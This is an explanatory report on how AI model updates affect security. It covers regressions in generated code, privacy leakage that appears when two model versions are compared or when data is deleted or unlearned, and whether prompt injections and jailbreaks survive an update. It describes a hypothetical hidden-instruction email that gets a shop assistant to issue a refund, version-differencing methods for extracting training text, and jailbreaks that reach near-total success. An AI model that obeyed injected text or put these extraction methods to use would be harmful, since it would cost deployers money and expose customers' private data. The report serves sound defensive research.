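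The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek were all more likely than earlier ones to write programs that an attacker can overload. Earlier models wrote a plain text search, which looks for exactly what the user typed. The newest ones treated the user's search as a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns such as "four digits followed by a letter". This makes the search more flexible, but some patterns force the program to try a huge number of possible matches. If each extra character doubles the work, a text of 30 characters can require more than a billion steps. An attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text could overload a server with one short request.

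Tests for this kind of overload are often unreliable. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) left them out of its main results because many depended on how much data a program should handle, which the task didn't specify. The regular-expression finding is more convincing because Santos de Moura and colleagues read the programs and found the same change in all three families.

Two more regressions involve memory and arithmetic, mostly in C. An out-of-bounds read happens when a program reads past the end of the memory set aside for some data, which can crash the program or reveal whatever is stored next, such as a password. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never made this mistake in their working programs, but OpenAI's newest models did. Cannavale and colleagues found the same pattern, with the rate rising from 0% for GPT-4o to 90% for GPT-4.1 and 100% for GPT-5.2, and from 0% for Claude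 3.7 Sonnet to 100% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers think newer models attempt more sophisticated memory handling and make subtle errors in it.

An integer overflow happens when a number becomes too large for the space that holds it. For example, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 in a signed 32-bit integer can give −2,147,483,648. The rate of integer overflows was close to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of all the newest models.

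Two weaknesses were common in code from almost every model, old or new. In log injection, a program copies a user's text into its activity log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can add a line that looks like a genuine entry. HTTP response splitting is a similar mistake in the headers a website sends to a browser that can let an attacker control the rest of the page. Removing the line breaks fixes both. More than half of GPT-5's working programs did this for response splitting, but OpenAI's newest models lost part of that gain.

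Several of the 31 weaknesses have only one or two tasks in the benchmark, so the percentages for individual weaknesses are much less certain than the overall gaps. Luna's decline extends across most of the 16 weaknesses, which makes it firmer evidence than the percentage for any single weakness.

### Why an earlier study was more pessimistic

Cannavale and colleagues concluded that newer models were smarter but not safer. They tested 12 models on the same benchmark, four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. Each model wrote ten programs per task, for 14,280 in total. With ten attempts, the gap was 10 points for the newest version of GPT, 17.7 for Claude and 25.2 for Llama.

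The disagreement is partly over how to describe the results. The earlier paper calls the improvement in GPT and Claude marginal, at about 5 points, but that figure covers only the first update in each family. Across all four versions, by its own estimates, the gap narrowed by 21.6 points for GPT and 12.9 for Claude. The two studies' measurements of GPT agree closely: with one attempt, the gap fell from 36.0 to 14.4 points in the earlier study and from 30 to 13 in the later one. Cannavale and colleagues had switched off reasoning for GPT-5.2, so reasoning can't be the only cause of OpenAI's progress.

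The two studies disagree about open-weight models. The earlier study found no significant improvement in Llama and took this as a sign that open-weight models were stagnating. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that all five open-weight families they tested improved, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap of 28 points was close to the 29.6 points of Llama 4 Scout, the newest Llama in the earlier study. They didn't test Llama, so both results can be right, but one family was too few to support a conclusion about all open-weight models. The comparison between the last two Llama versions was also awkward, because the earlier study's researchers lacked the hardware for the largest Llama 4 model and used a smaller one.

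The studies also differ on programming languages. Cannavale and colleagues calculated one gap per language and found that language made little difference to the trend. Santos de Moura and colleagues looked at each weakness separately and found large differences between languages. For example, 73% of working programs in Go and 71% in C failed to check properly that a digital signature, such as the one on a login token, was genuine. Only 4% failed in Python, where the standard tool requires the programmer to name the accepted method. The same update could therefore affect a team that writes in Python quite differently from one that writes in Go.

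Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) is bleaker, reporting an average pass rate of 56%, up from 55% a year earlier. But this average pools models from many providers, so individual model families may have improved even though the average barely changed. Veracode also sells code scanning. According to its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the test relies on a scanner and covers just four weaknesses, including log injection, which hardly any model avoids.

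### Larger programs, security reminders and agents

Both studies of successive versions tested single functions, without asking for secure code or using the tools or code review that a software team might use. Real work differs in all of these ways, and other research suggests how much each difference matters.

Coding agents still seem to write insecure code when they work on larger programs. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding much of a project. The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but even the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. The secure share was no lower for whole projects than for single functions, and for some agents it was higher. Agents may tend to recreate the original mistake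 when they fill a gap in existing code, but can avoid it when they design the whole project. The low scores partly reflect the choice of difficult cases, so they don't show that agents are less secure than models working alone.

Asking a model for secure code helps, but how much depends on the model. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working, secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by only 1.1 points. A team that always includes such a sentence might therefore see a different change between two versions than the change measured by a benchmark without it.

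More elaborate security instructions can make an agent's code less likely to work. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) told an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet to list the likely weaknesses before it started. The share of tasks with secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share with working solutions fell from 57% to 50%.

Zhao and colleagues also compared two versions of Gemini inside three agent programs. Gemini 3 Pro solved far more of the 186 tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro and produced a larger number of secure solutions in all three programs. But on the tasks that every tested model solved, its solutions were secure 21.4% of the time, compared with 30.4% for the older version. The newer version was more secure in one of the three programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only about 24 tasks in one program and fewer than 40 in each of the others, so the shared set was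 small, and the lower overall rate could be either a regression or due to chance.

Code review could catch many of these weaknesses. When Sun and colleagues asked coding agents to look for bugs in insecure code they had just written, the agents identified the weakness 69.9% of the time on average. A separate review step is therefore worth having even when the same model writes and reviews the code.

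Existing code can also affect the security of what a new version writes. Sun and colleagues removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to replace it. GPT-5.6 Sol's replacements were secure 91% of the time when similar code elsewhere in the project was secure, and 42% of the time when it was insecure. Across five models, the average difference was 35.4 percentage points. Telling the agents not to copy bugs from existing code reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it. A new version may therefore copy insecure code that an older version left in a project, even if it would have written secure code in a clean one.

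## How updates can expose private data

An update can leak private information even when nobody jailbreaks the model and all the code it writes is secure. Suppose the furniture shop fine-tunes its assistant on past customer emails and repeats the training every few months with a fresh batch. The new version may memorise details that the old one didn't. Somebody with access to both versions may be able to work out which emails the shop added or removed. Details that the shop believed it had deleted may also become recoverable again. In each case the information leaks from the model's weights, whereas attackers who use prompt injection usually steal records that the assistant can look up.

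### New versions memorise different data

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models to measure how much of 200 books each had memorised. They took overlapping passages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), gave the model the first half of each, and calculated the probability that it would continue with the exact second half. A model that gave every correct token a 90% probability would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time ($0.9^{50}$), so a high probability for the whole second half is strong evidence of memorisation.

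Llama 1 65B could reproduce passages covering 25% of the first Harry Potter novel, each with a probability of at least 1%. For Llama 3.1 70B, a later model of similar size, the figure was 91%. Both models had memorised less than 0.4% of a more obscure novel, *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that included both books, so a tester who looked only at that average would have missed how much of the Harry Potter novel it had memorised.

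A famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, while a customer's address may appear only once. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied this rarer kind of text. They inserted real email addresses, each only once, into Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older and fairly small model, on those articles. Then they gave the model 25,000 snippets of ordinary web text and counted the addresses that appeared in its replies.

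Borkar and colleagues found that adding some people's addresses to a model's training data exposed other people's addresses. They trained ten models, the first on 10% of the addresses, the second on 20%, and so on up to the full set. They extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half the set and 283 from the model trained on all of it. Some increase is expected, because the last model had more addresses to leak. But addresses that were already in the smaller sets also leaked more in 41 of 45 comparisons between models. In the most extreme case, about 7.5 times as many of them were extracted.

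Addresses could also become extractable long after the model was trained on them. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation, and it was usually caused by later training text that resembled the address, such as mentions of other people with the same first name. They found 177 cases. When they repeated the relevant training without the overlapping text, all but 10 of the addresses stopped leaking. Similar text could also make an address extractable again after the model had apparently forgotten it.

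Removing data had a similar effect. The researchers deleted every address they had extracted and retrained the model, which then leaked addresses it had not leaked before. They had to delete and retrain four times before the same prompts produced no addresses. Because retraining is partly random, they also trained five models without deleting anything, and these leaked fewer new addresses than the models trained after deletions. The newly exposed addresses had been close to leaking from the start.

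Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, had already seen this in image classifiers. They used membership inference, an attack for guessing whether a particular record was in the training data. When set to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 images from outside the training data, the attack correctly identified 1.5% of the training images. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed of the 50,000 training images and retrained, and the share of the other 45,000 that the attack identified rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

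Removing an unusual image exposed only a few similar ones. In one case, removing ten images raised the attack's accuracy on another image from 66% to 81%. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by having carefully chosen records deleted to expose someone else's records.

In one study, removing 5,000 random images made no difference to the attack's overall success, whereas in the other, removing a random 10% of the email addresses exposed new ones. Both results can be right, because the people at risk can change while the overall success rate stays the same. For the furniture shop, a privacy test of one version is therefore a poor guide to whose details the next version will reveal.

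### Comparing two versions

Two releases can reveal something that neither reveals alone. Suppose the shop publishes the average age of its 99 customers, 40.0, and updates it to 40.3 when one more person joins. The total has risen from 3,960 to 4,030, so the new customer is 70. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to explain why updates help attackers. In its tests on images of clothing, an attacker guessing whether an image was in the data used for an update was right 52% of the time with one model, barely better than chance, and 79% of the time when it also had access to updated models.

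Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, went further and recovered the text itself. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Training on a sentence raises the probabilities of its words, so the sentences whose probabilities rise most between two versions probably resemble the new training data. The differential score of a phrase $t_1 \dots t_n$ adds up these rises:

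$$\text{DS}(t_1 \dots t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\,p_{\text{new}}(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1}) - p_{\text{old}}(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})\,\big]$$

Here $p(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$ is the probability that a version gives to token $t_i$ after reading the tokens before it. Suppose the shop retrains its assistant on a batch that includes an email about a customer called Marta, and each word is one token:

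| Word | Old version | New version | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| returned | 0.020 | 0.320 | 0.300 |
| the | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.050 |
| wardrobe | 0.010 | 0.610 | 0.600 |
| **Differential score** | | | **0.952** |

Suppose the four probabilities for a stock phrase, "Thanks for your help", change from 0.05, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.40 to 0.06, 0.61, 0.69 and 0.42. Its score is only 0.03, but multiplying the four probabilities in each case shows that the new version is about 33 times as likely to write the stock phrase as the sentence about Marta. An attacker who compared the two versions would find the sentence about Marta, while one who had only the new version and looked for its most likely phrases would find the stock phrase.

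The researchers also used a relative version of the score, which divides each rise by the old probability. This version gives more weight to words that were previously very unlikely, and it is less affected by random differences between training runs. In the example, "wardrobe" would contribute 60 and "the" only 0.1.

A score means little on its own, so Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues rank it against other phrases. The differential rank of a phrase $s$ is the number of phrases of the same length that score higher:

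$$\text{DR}(s) = \big|\{\,s' : |s'| = |s|,\ \text{DS}(s') > \text{DS}(s)\,\}\big|$$

The most exposed phrase has rank 0. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{20}$ five-word phrases, which is too many to score. The researchers' program therefore builds phrases word by word and keeps only the highest-scoring beginnings, so it can miss a phrase that starts with common words.

To test the method, the researchers planted made-up five-word sentences, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices", in part of the training data. In most tests, the planted sentence had rank 0. Sentences made entirely of rare words were the easiest to find. One such sentence scored 2.83 out of 5 in one model trained on Reddit comments and 3.22 in another, even when it made up only about one in a million words of the training data.

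They also retrained a Reddit model with messages from an online discussion group about the Middle East. The sentence "Turkey searched an American plane" appeared six times in the messages and never in the Reddit data. Given only the word "Turkey", a comparison of the old and new versions ranked that sentence second, while a search of the new version alone didn't place it in the top 10,000 results. But the comparison also gave a high score to "Partition of northern Israel", which appeared nowhere in the messages. An attacker can reliably learn what the new data is about and sometimes recover exact sentences.

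### Attempts to hide the difference

The shop couldn't rely on hiding one customer's email by adding plenty of harmless text to the same update. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues retrained a model from scratch, adding public text up to the amount of original data, the score of a planted sentence stayed at 3.04. Continuing to train the old version on the new data takes less compute, but it generally made planted sentences easier to find.

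Another round of training helped. When the researchers trained the updated model on other public text and released only the final version, the planted sentence's score fell from 3.27 to 0.26. But Borkar and colleagues later found that forgotten addresses can return when new training text resembles them, so a low score may not last.

Another defence is to show users only the most likely next tokens instead of the full list of probabilities. The fewer tokens the new version showed, the less the recovered sentences resembled the private data. Users who need only the top few suggestions lose no quality. The remaining defence tested, differential privacy, provides a mathematical guarantee of privacy but made the models much worse.

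### Who could make the comparison

The original attack needs the full list of next-token probabilities from both versions. Anyone who downloads two versions of an open-weight model can get this, but customers of a commercial API get much less. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude as giving no probabilities, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as giving probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens.

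Support for token log probabilities can vary between models and interfaces from the same provider. A forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an OpenAI error message saying that reasoning models don't support them. But another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did return them with reasoning switched off. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the feature for Gemini on Google's cloud, while a developer complains in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that a newer Google interface leaves it out. None of these reports covers the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

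A list of twenty tokens may be enough for an attacker who already knows how a sentence begins. In the example, "Marta" has a probability of only 0.3% as an opening word and probably wouldn't make the list, but after "Marta returned the", "wardrobe" would top it. If an API gives no probabilities, an attacker could estimate them by sending the same request repeatedly. This takes many requests for rare words, since a word with a probability of 0.1% appears only about ten times in 10,000 replies.

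Getting access to both versions is easier, because providers often keep an old snapshot running for months after releasing its successor. The attacker could also have saved the old version's outputs. A bigger obstacle is that a commercial upgrade changes much more than the data. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compared models with the same design and similar training, but between two generations of GPT or Claude, the traces of one person's record would probably be lost among many other differences.

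A model that a deployer has fine-tuned is a more promising target, because an attacker may be able to compare it with the original, and most of the difference comes from the deployer's own data. The furniture shop's customers see only finished emails, but a contractor with API access might also see the model's probabilities.

Direct evidence about commercial models is limited. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, 2026) showed that they leak memorised text. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of a book after a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4.0%. But the study tested only one version from each provider, so its results can't show whether an update increased or reduced leakage. The experiments that recovered text by comparing versions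 used small or open models, and nobody seems to have published a successful attack of this kind on two versions of a commercial model.

### Deleting a record can reveal it

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Suppose Marta asks the shop to delete her emails, and it does so in the most thorough way available, by training a new version of the model without them. Anyone who kept the old version can now run the comparison in reverse, looking for text that the new version is less likely to produce. That text probably came from the deleted emails.

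In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps an attacker. They fine-tuned two small open models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B, on several text datasets, then repeated the training without 10% of the data. The attacker knew the beginning of each deleted passage and tried to recover the rest by using the old version's predictions to steer the new version's. The table gives the share of deleted passages that the attacker completed exactly.

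| Deleted data | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Simulated patient records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

Deletion works almost perfectly against an attacker who has only the new version. Most of the danger comes from the old version, which would leak the data even if nobody had asked for its deletion. But for an attacker who already had the old version, the new version's release more than doubled the success rate at recovering the news articles from Phi-1.5. The gain was smaller when the old version had memorised the data thoroughly, because less was left to recover.

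The patient records were invented, but the method would work the same way on real ones. The attacker needed to know only details such as a patient's name and date of birth. Like the original comparison attack, this one requires probabilities from both versions, though the attacker could have saved the old version's probabilities before the deletion.

A deletion is hard to hide. The number of deleted passages had little effect on the attack's success, so a provider can't rely on processing many requests together. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as was deleted reduced the attack's success only slightly. Adding random noise during training could block most of the extra leakage, but only with so much noise that the model learned almost nothing from the data it was supposed to keep.

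Refusing deletion requests would be worse, because every future version could then leak the record to people who never had the old one. The shop can reduce the risk by withdrawing the old version everywhere before it releases the new one, and by never giving users token probabilities. It can't recall copies that others have already downloaded. Removing Marta's details may also make other customers' details easier to extract.

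### Deleted data that comes back

Retraining a large model from scratch for every deletion request would be very expensive, so many developers instead use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights until the model stops producing the unwanted text. The weights may still contain the text in some form, and a later update can cause the model to produce it again.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that compressing a model can undo unlearning. After unlearning, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, but this rose to 83% when each weight was stored in 4 bits. These averages cover the unlearning methods that try to preserve the model's other abilities. Methods that don't left the models useless.

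Rounding explains the result. Each weight moves to the nearest value on a grid, and with $N$ bits the distance between grid values is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $\max |w|$ is the size of the largest weight. If that is 200, the grid values are 25 apart with 4 bits and about 1.6 apart with 8. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 34. With 4 bits, both values round to 25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 34.4, and the change survives. Developers keep the changes small to avoid damaging the rest of the model, which is why 4-bit rounding erases so many of them. Compression to 8 bits made little difference in the experiments.

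Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted text. In a test with the Harry Potter novels, this lowered one unlearning method's score for word-for-word recall after compression from 75.6 to 16.4, compared with 99.8 before any unlearning. But the side effects could be severe. With another method, the model's truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2. A newer method, *KUDA* (2026), reportedly withstands both 4-bit and 8-bit compression, so compression doesn't always undo unlearning.

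Other evidence also suggests that unlearning often hides information without erasing it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after unlearning and found that most of the change was in the layers that produce the output, with little in the first two-thirds of the layers. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) found that models could still answer questions about material similar to what they had supposedly forgotten. If Marta's address appears in both a complaint and an order confirmation, unlearning the complaint may leave the address in the model.

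Compressing a model could therefore bring back deleted data, whether a provider does it to release a cheaper version or a deployer does it to run an open model on its own machines. Both should also test the compressed version for deleted data.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one record. The developer usually achieves it by capping each record's influence at every training step and adding random noise. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A training method $F$ is differentially private with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for every set of possible outcomes $O$,

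$$\Pr[F(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[F(D') \in O] + \delta$$

The term $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, including Marta's email makes any outcome at most about 11% more likely, so an attacker learns almost nothing about whether it was included. If $\varepsilon$ is 5, including it could make an outcome up to about 148 times as likely, so the guarantee is weak.

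The guarantee applies to one record and one release. If Marta sent 20 emails and the shop protects each with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the combined $\varepsilon$ is 2, so including her emails could change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to 7.4. The shop would do better to treat everything from one customer as a single record.

Repeated releases weaken the guarantee in a similar way. Suppose the shop trains a new version every month with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, and Marta's record is in the data each time. One version allows a factor of 1.65. An attacker who sees all twelve can combine the evidence, so the factors multiply and the values of $\varepsilon$ add up:

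$$(e^{0.5})^{12} = e^{6} \approx 403$$

The values of $\delta$ add up too. More careful accounting can give a lower total over many releases, but the total still grows. To keep the total $\varepsilon$ at 0.5 for the year under the simple rule, the shop would have to train each version with $\varepsilon$ at about 0.04, which requires much more noise.

A strong privacy guarantee would ease the conflict over deletion. If only the January version was trained on Marta's record, later versions add nothing to her total privacy loss. Comparing the January and February versions also reveals little about her, because the January version barely depended on her record.

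Training this way can make a model much less accurate. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tried it on small models, the comparison attack no longer found the planted sentence, but the models' accuracy at predicting the next word fell from about 23% to 11.9% with an $\varepsilon$ of 5 and 13.3% with an $\varepsilon$ of 111. The models mostly predicted very common words, so it is unsurprising that they didn't leak the sentence. Protecting an entire update is a more fundamental problem, because a new version that can't reveal anything about the new data as a whole can't be much better than the old version.

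Large values of $\varepsilon$ may still stop particular attacks, but they are risky to rely on. Jagielski and colleagues tested differentially private models against attackers who could see updates, and found that small values protected well but large values gave only modest protection. In some settings, the measured leakage came within a factor of 2.0 to 3.6 of the theoretical worst case.

Even a small $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee that a model won't reveal a piece of text. Differential privacy limits how much one record changes the model's behaviour, but the model may have learned the same text from other data. If the model would complete a sentence with a 20% probability without Marta's record, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 allows up to 33% with the record. Liu, Evans and Xiong therefore propose measuring extraction directly, by the average number of requests an attacker would need to get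 a protected passage out of the model. If that number fell from a million for one version to a thousand for the next, the update would have caused a privacy regression, whatever the new version's $\varepsilon$.

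## Whether a known weakness survives an update

A deployer who knows of a weakness in one version will want to know whether the next version still has it. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant once refunded an order that didn't exist because of hidden text in an email. The text was disguised as a note from the accounts department and contained an instruction to pay. After the provider's next update, a tester sends the same email and the assistant ignores the note. Whether the shop can consider the weakness fixed depends on what counts as the same weakness.

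### Four tests of sameness

The shop could ask whether the same input still works, word for word, or whether the same technique works after some adjustment, such as rewording the fake note. It could instead ask whether an outsider can still reach the same harmful result, an undeserved refund, by any route, or whether the same cause remains, which here is that the assistant can't reliably tell its owner's instructions from text it is only supposed to read.

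The table shows how the answers can differ for four possible changes. An input or technique "works" here if it gets the assistant to try to issue the refund.

| Change | Same input works | Same technique works | Same result reachable | Same cause remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider trains the model to ignore this one email | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The provider adds a filter that catches fake staff notes | No | No | Yes, with a different kind of hidden instruction | Yes |
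| The shop makes staff approve every refund | Yes | Yes | No, if staff are careful | Yes |
| The model learns never to take orders from emails | No | No | Yes, if a customer lies about a broken table | No |

The same email can even succeed for a new reason. A later version might pay the refund because it treats the note as evidence that the accounts department has approved it, rather than as an instruction to follow.

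The shop can lose money as long as the harmful result is reachable, and knowing the cause is the best way to predict what the next attack will look like. But resending the old email is by far the easiest test, so testers may be tempted to stop there. Researchers say an attack transfers when it is found on one version and also succeeds on another.

### Old attacks on new generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested whether attacks transfer between four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. An automated search started from 400 harmful requests, disguised them in different ways, and saved the best attack for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. After 200 rounds against one generation, Mitra replayed all the saved attacks on the other three. A small Llama model judged the replies, and an attack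 counted as successful only if the reply was not a refusal and contained harmful content.

The table gives the results for attacks evolved against each generation itself.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, all types | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Harmful answers, cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Harmful answers, misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
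| Any answer other than a refusal | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |

Replayed attacks succeeded far less often. Their success rate ranged from 1.4% to 7.9% depending on the pair of generations, and was lowest on Gemma 4.

These percentages understate how many working attacks survive an update, because each collection also contains attacks that never worked on their original target. About 33.7% of the Gemma 3 collection worked on Gemma 3 and 2.4% worked on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of the working attacks (2.4/33.7) survived. Between 4.5% and 6.7% of each replayed collection worked on Gemma 3. Only 19.0% of the Gemma 2 collection had worked on Gemma 2, so the surviving share there could be as high as a quarter or a third, but in both cases most of the working attacks stopped working.

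The success rate of the Gemma 2 attacks fell from 19.0% to less than 7% on Gemma 3, but a fresh search for attacks showed that Gemma 3 was the weakest of the four generations. A tester who had only the Gemma 2 attacks would have mistakenly recorded a large improvement in safety.

The move from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 shows how the tests can come apart within one update. Nearly all the old inputs failed. Harmful answers about cybercrime also became almost unreachable for a fresh search, but the search still got misinformation out of Gemma 4 about half the time. (The misinformation figure varied a great deal between runs.)

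### Three runs and a correction

Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run, but Mitra does not claim that the differences are statistically significant. The search ran only three times on each generation, with a different random seed each time. Attacks within a run build on one another, so they aren't independent evidence, and a comparison of two generations has only six results.

A permutation test asks how often such a clean separation would arise if the generation made no difference. Six results can form two groups of three in $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ ways. In two of these, one group has all the high results and the other all the low ones. The smallest possible p-value is therefore

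$$\frac{2}{20} = 0.10$$

which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the gap. With four runs per generation, a clean separation would give 2/70, or about 0.03. Mitra recommends at least five. A simpler check gave a similar picture: when the 400 requests went to the models without any evolved disguise, Gemma 3 answered 11.3% of them harmfully, compared with 5.2% for Gemma 2 and 4.6% for Gemma 4.

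The study's first version, *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2026), reported much more transfer. It counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if an attack asked for a fake news story and got a paragraph on how fake news spreads. By that standard, 44–46% of replayed attacks worked on Gemma 3 and 14–18% on Gemma 4. The November 2026 revision reports 4.5–6.7% for Gemma 3 and 1.4–2.8% for Gemma 4.

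Counting every non-refusal as a success had overstated success by 2 to 3 times for attacks on their original target, but by 6 to 16 times for replayed attacks. An old attack often still gets a harmless answer from a new model generation. The first version had also reported a statistically significant result (p = 0.030), which Mitra traced to a fault in the test's code.

The correction did not change the order of the four generations, but it weakened the explanation for Gemma 4. The first version took the low transfer to Gemma 4 as a sign that its safety gains extended beyond the earlier attacks. The corrected results show low transfer between all the generations, so the low transfer to Gemma 4 is little evidence about that model in particular.

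Even the corrected rates depend on a small model's labels. A larger Llama model rechecked 46 replies that the small one had labeled harmful and gave 34 of them the same label. The generations also differ in size, from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so the results don't isolate the effect of safety training.

### A jailbreak that needed no changes

A known attack can also remain fully effective after an update. In May 2026, FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it succeeded 100%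 of the time without any changes.

This took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other techniques each succeeded 99.6% of the time, and the jailbroken model remained almost as capable as usual in biology, chemistry and coding.

The DeepSeek and Gemma results are compatible. The Gemma replay rates are averages over large collections of machine-made attacks, each built around a particular request, whereas Struppek and colleagues used one general-purpose attack that somebody had thought worth sharing. A low average replay rate gives little reassurance if the collection includes an attack like that one.

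Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They found that transfer depends on how well a jailbreak works on the original model and on how similarly the two models represent text internally. Training the original model to imitate the target's answers to harmless requests also made attacks transfer better. If V4-Pro represents text much as V3.2 did, a strong jailbreak for one should work on the other. However, FAR.AI did not measure that similarity, and another possible explanation is that DeepSeek never trained the new model against the attack.

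Evidence is mixed on whether attack techniques, as opposed to exact inputs, keep working after an update. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models, especially within the same family. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal changes, but this is an impression from the experiments, not a measured rate.

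Some techniques work across providers as well as versions. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a model from Moonshot, another Chinese company, with the same kind of technique used in one of the attacks on V4-Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% of those that used the technique.

### What a failed attack tells a deployer

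If the old email still works on the new version, the shop knows the weakness is still there. If the email fails, the shop can't be sure the weakness was fixed, because an input can stop working for other reasons.

Suppose the shop thinks there is a 50% chance that the update removed the cause of the weakness. If it did, the email will fail. If it didn't, the email might still fail 90% of the time, because the new model reacts slightly differently to its exact wording. The Gemma results make a figure of that size plausible. Once the email has failed, the probability that the cause is gone is

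$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 53\%$$

so the test has told the shop almost nothing. Now suppose a skilled tester spends a day rewording the email and looking for other ways in, and would succeed 95% of the time if the cause were still there. If that attempt fails too, the same calculation with 0.05 in place of 0.9 gives about 95%.

*Do Anything Now* (2023) tested jailbreaks collected from online communities on three snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The jailbreaks succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March 2023 snapshot, 67.1% on the June one and 10.3% on the November one. Anyone who reran the old jailbreaks would have concluded that OpenAI had nearly solved the problem.

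The researchers then put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 equals, into the blocked jailbreaks, and the November snapshot still refused to answer. It seemed to be reacting to the wording of the jailbreaks rather than the harmful requests inside them. It also answered forbidden questions asked directly about as often as the March snapshot (41.6% in November, 41.0% in March). Small changes to the wording raised the success rate of the best jailbreak from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and an attacker typically needed fewer than ten attempts to exceed the original rate. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. Liu and colleagues later suspected the same when they found this snapshot unusually resistant.

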